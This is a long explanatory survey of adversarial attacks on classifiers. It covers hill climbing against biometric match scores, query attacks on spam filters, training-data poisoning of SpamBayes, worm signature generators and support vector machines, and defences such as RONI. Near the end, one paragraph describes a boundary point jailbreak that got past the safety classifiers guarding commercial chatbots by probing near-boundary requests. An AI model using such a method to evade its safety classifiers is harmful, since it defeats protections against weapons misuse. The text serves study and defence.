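A biometric system that reports its match score helps an attacker much more than a detector that answers only yes or no. The attacker doesn't have to look for the threshold, because any change that brings his sample closer to the stored template raises the score. Colin Soutar and two co-workers described an attack of this kind, called hill climbing, in 1999. The attacker makes small changes to the sample and keeps those that raise the score, until the score is near a peak.

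Companies that sold biometric systems claimed at the time that nobody could recreate a person's picture from a template. They argued that a template holds only a few hundred bytes in a proprietary format and records features of a small part of the image. Some people therefore treated templates as anonymous data, much like the scrambled passwords a computer stores.

Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, showed that the template's size and format were beside the point. His program never looked at the template. It sent pictures to a face recognition server, named the person it wanted to match and read the score that came back. It worked like this:

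1. It scaled the faces in a local collection to the same size, with the eyes in the same place. From these it computed 300 eigenfaces, patterns of light and dark that add up in different proportions to make different faces.
2. It submitted the faces in the collection and started from one of them, normally the one with the highest score.
3. It added several small amounts of one eigenface to the picture, submitted each version and kept the best.
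4. It repeated this with the other eigenfaces until the score stopped rising.

The program tried six amounts per round and settled after about 2,500 rounds, or some 15,000 comparisons. In one typical run, Adler deliberately started from a face that looked unlike the target. The score rose from 0.72 (two very different people) to 0.94 (a very probable match), with most of the gain coming early. The program mainly changed the eyebrows, nose and mouth. It left the hair, ears and width of the face alone, probably because the template did not record them. An average of four runs from different starting faces showed the target's main features, along with some obvious flaws.

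The reconstructed face could fool the software and help a person recognise somebody. Adler gave the example of an agency that had permission to check its records against a database of wanted people and could use the scores to reconstruct the wanted people's faces. In *Can images be regenerated from biometric templates?* (2003), he reported trying the method on three commercial products. His slides *Regenerate Face Recognition Images* (2003) explain that he took the eigenfaces and the targets from different collections to show that an attacker doesn't need an accurate model of the people he is after.

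Fifteen thousand comparisons is a lot against a lax system. If the false accept rate is 1%, an attacker who submits strangers' faces will usually get in after a hundred or so. Hill climbing is worthwhile only if it is faster than such guessing. In 2009 researchers tested a more general version of hill climbing on an eigenface recognition system. With the best settings, it broke into over 85% of the accounts they attacked, and it was faster than guessing at every threshold they tried.

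### Rounded scores and encrypted templates

The BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a standard interface for biometric software, had already recommended in 2001 that the software round the scores it reports. A small improvement then usually leaves the reported score unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which of his changes helped.

Adler (2004), in *Images can be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, found a way round this. Suppose the software rounds scores down to whole numbers and the attacker's picture has a true score of 7.40. A change that raises it to 7.45 still produces a 7, so the attacker can't tell that it helped. He therefore spoils part of the picture until the true score drops to 6.98 and the software reports 6. The same change now raises the score to about 7.03, and the software reports 7. He keeps the change and removes the damage. In Adler's program, the damage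 was random noise in one quarter of the picture, and the change was the eigenface, added to the opposite quarter. The watermark pirate used the same trick when he greyed his test picture, since a rounding step is also a threshold.

Adler tried the attack on five faces at three levels of rounding. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on an ordinary computer. He judged the results by the estimated probability that two pictures with a given score show the same person. For a representative face, that probability started at 0.229.

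| Rounding step | Probability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (in effect none) | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 |

The coarsest rounding protected the system somewhat. Adler reported that the picture made under it would not have passed a system set to a 1% false accept rate. But he used only 100 eigenfaces and stopped after 3,000 rounds, and he expected a longer search to do better.

Encrypting the stored templates doesn't stop hill climbing either, because the system decrypts them to make the comparison and the attacker uses only the result. Some designers therefore tried to avoid the comparison by using biometric encryption, which locks a secret key with data from the owner's fingerprint or face and releases it only when given a fresh sample from the same person. The system stores no readable template and reports no score.

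Adler answered that a score may still leak. According to *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems*, it is extremely hard to design a method that reveals everything for a close sample and nothing for a slightly worse one. The method has to correct the differences between two samples of the same finger, and its intermediate results can show how many differences there were. An attacker can use any such quantity as a match score if it rises as his guess improves. Adler tried this on a simplified version of a scheme that Soutar and others published in 1998. He improved his guess step by step until he had an estimate of the enrolled image, then used that estimate to unlock the key.

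Feng Hao, Ross Anderson and John Daugman published a stronger scheme in *Combining Crypto with Biometrics Effectively* (2006). Daugman had invented the usual method of iris recognition, which turns a picture of an iris into a code of 2,048 bits. Two scans of the same eye typically differ in 10% to 20% of those bits. The scheme works in three steps:

1. It picks a random key of 140 bits and expands it to 2,048 bits with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a decoder to repair a limited number of wrong bits.
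2. It combines the result with the owner's iris code, bit by bit, and stores the combination on a token such as a smart card, along with a hash of the key. The hash lets the system check a key without storing it.
3. When the owner returns, it removes the new iris code from the combination. What remains is the expanded key, with errors wherever the two scans differ, and the decoder repairs these.

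Hao and his co-workers tested the scheme with ten scans of each of 70 eyes and recovered the key from the correct eye 99.5% of the time. The hash shows only whether a key is right, so it doesn't help an attacker who is hill climbing. The decoder may help him more, because it repairs the code in blocks of 64 bits, and a thief who has the token can run it on his own computer and see how many bits it changed in each block. Adler's attack on the older scheme doesn't prove that this information would be enough. Hao and his co-workers estimated that a thief who had the token and knew exactly how the bits of an iris code depend on one another might need only about 2⁴⁴ guesses, far fewer than the 2¹⁴⁰ that the key's length suggests.

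### Learning good words from a filter

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming attacked his own spam filter, POPFile, for a talk at MIT. He described the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). When he added random words to a short spam message without using feedback, the filter let through 0.04% of the altered messages.

Graham-Cumming then gave the imaginary spammer feedback by putting a web bug, a link to a picture on the sender's server, in each message. When a mail program displays the message, it fetches the picture, and the sender learns that this copy got through. Tim Peters of SpamBayes, quoted in Becker's *spam classification breaker* (2004), pointed out that the spammer can put the recipient's address in the link and so tell whose mail program fetched the picture. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) cites a BBC report that Graham-Cumming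 sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned the words the first one treated as signs of legitimate mail. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter.

The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled some readers. A contributor to *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. If so, the experiment had found words from his private life that would not be on a list of common English words.

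Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical because a spammer would have to send 10,000 messages to reach one person, and the attack fails if the mail program doesn't fetch pictures. The same contributor had occasionally seen spammers find someone's good words more easily, by replying to a message the person had posted on a public mailing list and quoting all of it. That method also targets one person at a time. The trade-off is different for a large provider, where one filter protects millions of people.

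Lowd and Meek worked out how to query such a filter efficiently. They saw that Graham-Cumming's method depends on luck, since a spammer whose test messages are all blocked learns very little. They therefore began with a procedure called FindWitness, which takes one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and turns the first into the second a word at a time. It first removes the words that aren't in the blocked message, then adds the ones that are missing. At some point the filter's decision changes, and the messages just before and after the change differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

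The First-N algorithm then adds words from a dictionary, one at a time, to the barely blocked message. If the filter passes the message, the added word is a good word. The algorithm stops when it has found as many good words as the spammer wants. It corresponds to the second step of the attack on watermarks, with words instead of pixels.

First-N finds good words in no particular order, while Best-N looks for the strongest ones by comparing them with bad words. It adds one bad word and one good word to the barely blocked message. If the filter passes the message, the good word outweighs the bad one. Testing every good word against the same bad word separates the stronger good words from the weaker ones, and Best-N repeats this with other bad words until it has isolated the strongest.

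Lowd and Meek ran each algorithm 100 times against their two Hotmail filters, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table compares the results with the best lists a spammer could have made without queries.

| Method | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
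| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Thirty good words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either the naive Bayes filter or the maximum entropy filter. Nine were enough for the maximum entropy filter, where good words had more weight. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that keeps weights small. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

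Whether 60,000 queries is too many depends on how much spam the attack would get through. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million spams through, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The spammer can send many tests at once, so the attack doesn't have to take long. It can fail, though, if FindWitness happens to cross the threshold with a word that has a very large weight. The blocked message may then be so far past the threshold that no single good word brings it back, and the spammer has to start again from another pair.

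### How few changes an attacker needs

A list of good words helps a spammer with all his mail. He might instead have one message that he wants to change as little as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, made this a mathematical problem. Let xᵃ be the input that the attacker would most like to send. Sending x instead costs him

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|

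where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest x that the classifier accepts. He begins with one accepted and one rejected input, and may then ask for the classifier's verdict on any input he likes. Lowd and Meek asked how close to the lowest cost he could get without the number of queries exploding as the number of features grows. Technically, they required it to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem.

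If a linear classifier's features can take any value, an attacker can provably find a change that evades it and is at most a fraction ε larger than the smallest change that would work, for any ε above zero. He finds a pair of inputs on either side of the threshold and narrows the gap between them by repeated halving. He then measures how far he has to move each of the other features to change the verdict, which gives him the relative weights. Because halving narrows the gap quickly, making ε ten times smaller adds only a few queries per feature.

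The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose he has to lower the score by 12, and one feature lowers it by 3 per unit of cost while another lowers it by 2. Changing only the first has a total cost of 4, changing only the second has a total cost of 6, and any mixture falls in between.

Spam is harder in one way because a word is either in the message or not, so the spammer can't adjust its value to put the score exactly on the threshold. Some words may change the verdict only when the rest of the message brings the score very close to the threshold. Finding the right combination amounts to the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method solves every case quickly. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is equally hard.

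The spammer doesn't need to know that much. They showed that if every change counts equally, he can always find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice as many changes as necessary. He starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts and treats it as a heavily changed version of his advertisement. He then undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with one new one, until he can do neither without the filter blocking the message.

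To see why this works, suppose the attacker has stopped at 20 changes although 9 would have been enough. Those 9 lower the score about as much as his 20 do, so the best of the 9 must lower it more than his two weakest changes combined. He could therefore have replaced those two with that one, so he would not have stopped. The full proof also has to deal with changes that appear in both sets.

Lowd and Meek ran a faster version of the procedure 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. These are the median results.

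| Words the spammer may use | Filter | Changes | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
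| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

At worst, the attack made 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well within the theoretical limit of 2. Trying only a short list of words cut the number of queries by over 90% and added only a few changes against the maximum entropy filter. The table leaves out runs in which the spammer never found two messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the threshold. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, usually because the headers, which he could not edit in this experiment, had already determined the classification. The theorems also assume that the filter never changes and always gives the same answer to the same message. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns would still help him after someone retrains the filter.

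### Limiting what an attacker can learn

The simplest defence is to give no feedback. Graham-Cumming wrote that blocking web bugs, delivery errors and notices of undelivered mail defeats an active attack "trivially". This also inconveniences legitimate users, who have to click to see the pictures in a newsletter and get no notice when they mistype an address. The defence hardly works for a shared filter, because Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer has a test account behind the same filter and can open it to see which messages got through. Other systems can't hide their decisions at all, since a recorder must either copy the film or not, and a lock must open for its owner.

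A biometric system can withhold its match scores, and Adler recommended that the software return only yes or no. This mainly inconveniences the people who build systems around the software, because they can no longer set their own thresholds or combine a mediocre fingerprint score with a good face score. As a result, users with poor fingerprints may be rejected more often. The protection is also limited, because once the system has accepted some stranger's face, an attacker can search for the threshold from there, as the watermark pirate does. More recently, researchers have reconstructed face templates almost perfectly from success and failure alone, and then recovered pictures of the faces, even though the systems they attacked keep the templates encrypted during comparison. They assumed that the attacker could submit many templates of his own making.

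Rate limits address that assumption. If a system allowed three attempts a day, Adler's 15,000 comparisons would take almost 14 years. But the limit burdens users whom the system often fails to recognize, whom Doddington and colleagues called goats. Someone whose finger the reader rejects 30% of the time will fail three times in a row on about one day in 37, and lose access until the next day. A malicious colleague can also lock a user out by failing on purpose. The limit does nothing if the attacker has copied the template and the software and runs the comparisons on his own computer, or if he owns the detector. Many newer watermark detectors are neural networks without a separate key, so once a company publishes one, anybody can erase or copy the marks it detects.

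The Philips engineers proposed a blurred threshold for such cases. Linnartz and colleagues replaced the threshold with a range from y₁ to y₂. Below the range the detector never reports a mark, above it the detector always does, and inside it the detector chooses at random, for example with

P(mark | y) = (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

where y is the score. A pirate who changes one pixel near the threshold now gets an unreliable answer. If the change raises the chance of "mark" from 50% to 51%, he needs about 10,000 answers to notice, where one used to be enough. To stop him from submitting the same picture 10,000 times, the detector derives its random choice from the picture itself, so that an identical picture always gets an identical answer. He can still submit 10,000 pictures with trivial differences. The patent claims that the method increases his work by several orders of magnitude, which makes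 the attack slower but not impossible.

A random threshold causes more mistakes. If the detector in the last section picks its threshold at random between 0.3 and 0.5, its false positives rise from one in six million unmarked pictures to about one in 7,000, and some people's recorders will refuse to copy their own holiday films. The owner could use a range of 0.5 to 0.7 instead, but the detector would then miss more marked copies that compression had damaged.

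Lowd and Meek doubted that adding noise to a spam filter's answers would protect it. If the filter errs at a fixed rate, the spammer can repeat each test and average the results. If it errs only near the threshold, he can recognize the threshold by the inconsistent answers. In both cases, the noise also makes the filter misclassify more of its users' mail.

Defenders can also watch for a suspicious series of queries near the boundary, as Quiring and colleagues did for their decision trees. To do this, the provider has to keep records of every user's queries over time.

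Attackers can also use repeated queries against chatbots, where AI companies run classifiers to block requests for help with, for example, building a weapon. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Xander Davies and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked these classifiers using only whether each query was flagged. An attacker trying to disguise a forbidden request has the same difficulty as Adler had with rounded scores. The classifier keeps blocking the request, so he can't tell whether his last change helped. Davies and colleagues therefore tested each disguise on milder versions of the request that were close to the boundary, where a slight improvement changes the classifier's decision. The attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It triggered many flags, and the researchers concluded that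 companies need to look for attacks across batches of queries as well as judging each query separately.

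## Corrupting the training data

A poisoner changes the classifier itself by supplying some of its training examples, so his later inputs may need no disguise, whereas an attacker who only sends queries has to tailor every input to the existing classifier. Poisoning is often possible because spam filters must retrain to stay current, and they retrain on mail that strangers sent.

### How much malicious error a learner can tolerate

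Theorists studied malicious training data well before spam filters used learning. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the mathematical definition of learning now known as "probably approximately correct". A learner receives random examples of an unknown rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a classifier whose error rate is below ε, whatever distribution the examples come from. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) added an adversary who may replace each example with probability β. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions was "only feasible with very low error rates".

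Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in 1988, proved him right. For almost any set of possible rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless

β < ε / (1 + ε)

An invented example shows why. Suppose a filter receives four kinds of message. Personal letters are always ham and pill advertisements are always spam, but the filter has to learn about newsletters and invoices. One of these two kinds is ham and makes up 10% of genuine ham. The other is spam and makes up 10% of genuine spam. The attacker supplies one example in eleven and labels it wrongly. Out of 1,100 messages with the label "ham", the filter then finds the following:

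| Kind of message | If newsletters are ham | If invoices are ham |
|---|---|---|
| Personal letters | 900 genuine | 900 genuine |
| Newsletters | 100 genuine | 100 from the attacker |
| Invoices | 100 from the attacker | 100 genuine |

The counts are the same in both columns, and the attacker can make the messages labelled "spam" match in the same way. No learner can tell the two cases apart, however many examples it receives. A wrong guess misclassifies 10% of ham and 10% of spam. One in eleven is 9.1%, the limit the formula gives when ε is 10%. In Kearns and Li's simpler statement, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% malicious error.

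Random mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones, because they tend to cancel out over many examples. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with any rate of randomly wrong labels below one half.

Kearns and Li also proved that a learner can come fairly close to the limit. If it has enough examples and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them, it succeeds whenever β is below ε/4, though finding that rule may take impossibly long. The limit is much stricter for a learner that sees examples of only one class. If there are n possible features and its rules are conjunctions, which list features and specify whether each must be present or absent, β must be below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and an ε of 10%, β must be below 0.1%.

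These theorems describe the worst case, and as Barreno noted, not all learning systems fit Valiant's model. Staying below the limit also does not guarantee that a system is safe, because the limit applies to the best possible learner. A program designed for uncorrupted data may fail well below that limit.

### Detectors and templates that keep adapting

*IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) described an early detector that kept learning from the users it monitored. The research institute SRI International built it with US Navy funding to detect break-ins on a shared computer and staff who abused their privileges. The system kept a statistical profile of each user's behaviour and reported large departures from it. Every day it added new data to the profile and reduced the weight of the old, so that the profile would follow gradual changes in the user's habits.

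An intruder's activity could therefore become part of the profile. The designers let a security administrator roll a profile back to exclude real violations, so that they would not "contaminate" it. But this works only if the administrator notices the violation, and a patient user might never trigger an alarm.

Suppose a simpler detector counts the files an employee copies each day. It raises an alarm if the count is more than 20% above his profile, and each night it calculates

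new profile = 0.9 × old profile + 0.1 × today's count

Suppose an employee's profile is 100 files a day and he copies 119. This triggers no alarm, and his profile rises to 101.9. If he copies 19% more than his profile every day, the profile grows by 1.9% a day and doubles in 37 days. In less than four months, he can copy 1,000 files in a day without triggering an alarm.

An attacker would have found IDES harder to train than this. It used 36 measures, took account of how they varied together, and could compare a user with a group of similar users. The group comparison is the best protection against slow training, because one employee's drift hardly moves the profile of a large group. It works only if the group's members do similar work.

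Some biometric systems also adjust the stored template whenever they accept a new sample, since faces change with age. Suppose a victim's face and an attacker's are 10 units apart on some scale of difference. The system accepts any sample within 2 units of the template, then moves the template a tenth of the way towards the sample. The attacker submits blends of the two faces, each 2 units from the current template in the direction of his own face. Each blend moves the template by 0.2 units, so after 40 blends the template is 2 units from his real face, close enough for the system to accept it.

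The victim's own logins pull the template back toward her face. If she logs in once for every blend the attacker submits, the template never gets more than 2 units from her face, so he has to submit blends more often than she logs in. Once the template is more than 2 units away, the system stops recognising her, and she may complain. Battista Biggio and other researchers demonstrated in 2012 that face templates can be poisoned.

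### Turning ordinary words into evidence of spam

When a filter retrains on spam that contains good words, it also starts giving higher spam scores to legitimate mail containing those words. Nelson and colleagues designed an attack on SpamBayes to cause this side effect deliberately. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains one filter on everybody's mail, and that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers. They also assumed that the organisation correctly labels all his messages as spam, so he doesn't have to deceive anyone about the label.

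SpamBayes first gives each word, or other token, a raw score:

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of spam and ham messages that contain the word w. The formula is Graham's b / (b + g) without the doubled ham count, except that SpamBayes counts the messages containing a word instead of the word's occurrences.

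Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word appears in 20 of the ham messages and none of the spam. Its score is 0, the strongest possible evidence of ham. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter learns them as spam. N_S rises to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 101, so

P(w) = 5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 20) = 505,000 / 607,020 ≈ 0.83

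The attack does less damage to words that appear in many ham messages. Before the attack, none of the words in this table appeared in spam, and all had a raw score of 0.

| Ham messages containing the word | Raw score after the attack |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 99 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 |

The attacker can therefore use about a hundred messages to make the filter treat rare words, but not the most common ones, as evidence of spam. This hurts users because the names and technical terms that identify a person's legitimate mail are mostly rare.

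SpamBayes then adjusts the raw score so that it doesn't rely too heavily on words it has seldom seen:

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score for a word that appears in none of them, and s determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh x. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, the score of the word in the example rises from 0.02 before the attack to 0.83 after it.

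To score a message, the filter takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher invented for pooling the results of independent tests:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tokens. S is the same calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). I is close to 1 if most of the tokens suggest spam and close to 0 if most suggest ham. By default, the filter calls a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and unsure in between. If ten words like the one in the example were the only evidence in a legitimate message, the attack would raise its score from almost 0 to about 0.99.

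### The dictionary attack

The attacker can also use the formula to choose which words to send. Adding a word to his message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so extra words never weaken the attack. If he knows nothing about the victim's mail, his best choice is to send every possible word, and an English dictionary is a practical substitute. Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack.

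They tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 messages, built from the email of the energy company Enron with added spam. The filter learned from 10,000 of them, half spam. The attackers used two word lists, a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions. About 61,000 words were on both lists, but the Usenet list also had slang and common misspellings, and it did more damage. When attack messages made up 1% of the training data (101 messages), the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack hardly changed how the filter treated spam. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from such a filter.

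The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues noted that at 2%, or 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many. The average original message therefore had fewer than 300 tokens, while each Usenet attack message had 90,000. A filter could refuse to learn from messages that long. The researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such a rule, but they did not test it.

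An attacker could, for example, divide the list among ten shorter messages. Each word would then appear in only a tenth of his messages, so he would have to send ten times as many to raise the scores by the same amount.

### Hiding one expected message

An attacker who knows what message the victim is expecting can send far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagined a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing the competitor's name, the names of its products and staff, and other words likely to be in the bid. After the next retraining, the filter may hide the bid while most other mail arrives normally. The customer has less reason to suspect the filter than after a dictionary attack, because the competitor might simply not have sent a bid.

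The researchers tested this focused attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using a filter trained on 5,000 messages. They varied the chance that the attacker would guess each word in the target. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. They reported that a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the attacker succeeded 32% of the time.

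The attack works even with poor guesses because the words the attacker guesses correctly become much more suspicious, while those he misses become only slightly less so. The missed words become less suspicious because the filter now has more spam messages in which they don't appear.

Twenty targets are too few for precise percentages, and the attack used more messages than a spammer would need for a dictionary attack. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training data, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Still, a company with a valuable contract at stake could easily send a few hundred emails to one customer.

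### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures whether a message makes the filter worse before the filter learns from it:

1. Pick 20 messages at random from the existing mail as a small training set, and 50 others as a test set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
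3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test set.
4. Repeat this with five random selections and average the results.
5. Discard the new message if it does too much harm.

The small training set makes the effect of a single message easy to see. Each dictionary attack message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between these figures caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The researchers called these experiments preliminary, and the gap could shrink with more varied mail or an attacker who sends shorter lists.

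The procedure requires a lot of computation because it trains ten small filters and makes 500 classifications for every new message. An organisation that retrains on 10,000 messages a week would have to train 100,000 small filters and make five million classifications. It could cut this work by about half by reusing the same random selections, but an attacker who learned which messages it had selected could then avoid damaging them.

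RONI did not detect the focused attack. It can measure how training data affects the filter's accuracy only on messages that have already arrived, while the focused attack aims to make the filter misclassify a message that the attacker expects to arrive later.

The researchers' other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam might still score higher than ham. They trained a filter on half of the available mail, scored the other half, and chose new thresholds from those scores. With these thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam, and it was unsure about only a moderate amount of ham. But it was also unsure about almost all spam, even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training data, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

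Barreno looked for a more general defence in robust statistics, which studies methods that a few bad data points can't distort much. An attacker who controls one reading out of a hundred can move the mean as far as he likes, but he needs to control about half of the readings to do the same to the median. Statisticians call the proportion he needs the method's breakdown point. In 2004 David Wagner recommended medians and trimmed averages for networks of sensors, where an attacker might capture a few devices.

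Robust learning methods are often less accurate on data that no attacker has tampered with. They also rely on most of the training data being untampered. The employee who copied more files each day supplied all the data in his own profile, so using a median would have slowed him down but not stopped him.

### Doubts about whether spammers would do it

Two years before the attack on SpamBayes, Graham-Cumming asked in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* whether the danger was real. He used "poisoning" broadly, to include adding good words to spam as well as corrupting a filter's training. He noticed that companies' opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, claimed that it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, as the author of the Bayesian filter POPFile,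 although he had published attacks on POPFile himself.

He found some evidence that corrupted training data could do harm. Stern, Mason and Shepherd had added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the percentage of messages it labeled spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack to get spam delivered. Bayesian filters commonly divide the number of spam messages containing a word by the total number of spam messages. An attacker can increase the total by sending many spam messages that contain none of the usual spam words. If "mortgage" appears in 500 of 1,000 spam messages, its frequency is 50%. After 9,000 more spam messages without the word, the frequency falls to 5%, and the filter treats "mortgage" as much weaker evidence of spam.

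Each of his attack messages had the headers of a real spam and a body consisting of one random eight-letter string, such as HLAHEJGE. The headers made the filter classify the message as spam, and the filter was set to learn automatically from its own decisions. He tested the filter on 10,075 of his own messages, 3,417 of them spam. Before the attack, the filter caught 99.80% of the spam. He then added between 10 and 100 one-word messages for every real spam.

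At the highest level, he had added 341,700 messages, and 101 of the 3,417 spams got through. That is almost 3,400 extra messages for each spam delivered. The attack also made the filter more accurate on legitimate mail, because one message that it had wrongly blocked now passed. The borrowed headers may partly explain the weak result, since each attack message strengthened the evidence from headers while weakening the evidence from words. A filter could defeat the attack by deleting rare words from its database or by not learning from its own decisions.

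Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable", and that it still deserved more research. Nelson and colleagues showed that a different attack needed only about a hundred messages. But their dictionary attack blocks legitimate mail, which helps a spammer only if the victim turns the filter off. The focused attack suits a business rival better than a spammer. *Misleading Learners* (2009), a later chapter by Nelson and colleagues, added an attack on training that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

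### Worms that write their own signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Around 2004, researchers began building systems that write signatures for new worms automatically, because a worm can spread faster than a human analyst can work. Such a system collects suspicious network traffic and looks for features that the samples share. Much of its training data therefore comes from the worm's author, who can put anything in it.

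Autograph, one of these systems, first looked for computers that were scanning the network for machines to infect, then made rules to block traffic like theirs. Barreno describes Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok's "allergy attack" on it. The attacker's computer scans the network until Autograph treats it as infected. The computer then sends packets that resemble legitimate requests to some website or service. Autograph learns a rule that blocks those requests, which cuts the network's users off from the service.

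In 2006 James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published attacks on Polygraph, another system they had built, which was designed for worms that disguise each copy differently. One of Polygraph's methods learned conjunctions, signatures that match only if every listed feature is present. In a red herring attack, the attacker includes extra features in the early copies of the worm, and the system adds them to the signature as requirements. The attacker then leaves one out, and the signature no longer matches the worm. When the defenders produce a new signature, the attacker can leave out another. Kearns and Li had already found that learners of conjunctions are fragile when they see only one class of example.

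Polygraph also had a method similar to naive Bayes. Newsome and his co-workers proposed attacking it by adding features of harmless traffic to the worm, so that the system would block harmless traffic containing them. Nelson and colleagues tested much the same idea on a real filter, SpamBayes. In 2006, Roberto Perdisci and others described a related attack in which a worm sends fake suspicious traffic along with its real attacks, so that the signature generator learns from the wrong samples.

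The easiest defense against the allergy attack would be to check each new signature against a store of normal traffic before using it. This check resembles RONI and has the same limitation, because it protects only the kinds of traffic in the store.

### Calculating the most harmful example

Nelson and colleagues could work out the best words to send because SpamBayes scores each word separately. In many other learners, changing one training example can affect how the classifier treats every feature. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published a way to calculate harmful examples for one of these, the support vector machine. This learner separates two classes by choosing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, with penalties for examples that fall on the wrong side. The examples closest to the boundary determine its position, so a false example in the right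 place can move it a long way.

The attacker starts with an ordinary example and gives it the wrong label. He calculates which small change to the example would most increase the classifier's errors on a separate set of data, makes that change and repeats the process. Unlike the attack on SpamBayes, this requires him to control the label as well as the content. A spammer can do that if the provider trusts "not spam" labels from accounts he controls, but not if other users supply the labels.

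Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, described a general procedure for designing poisoning and evasion attacks. The designer starts from a threat model, then looks for the change that best serves the attacker's goal within the limits that threat model sets. An attacker who can't see the training data can sometimes collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and prepare his attack on that. Biggio and Roli wanted defenders to design such attacks themselves before releasing a system. They also cited work on attacks against programs that group unlabeled data and programs that choose which features a classifier uses.

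The focused attack has remained difficult to defend against. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) examines what a learner can guarantee when the attacker chooses one input in advance and uses all his corrupted examples to get it misclassified. Because the defender doesn't know which input the attacker chose, the learner has to protect essentially every possible input at once.

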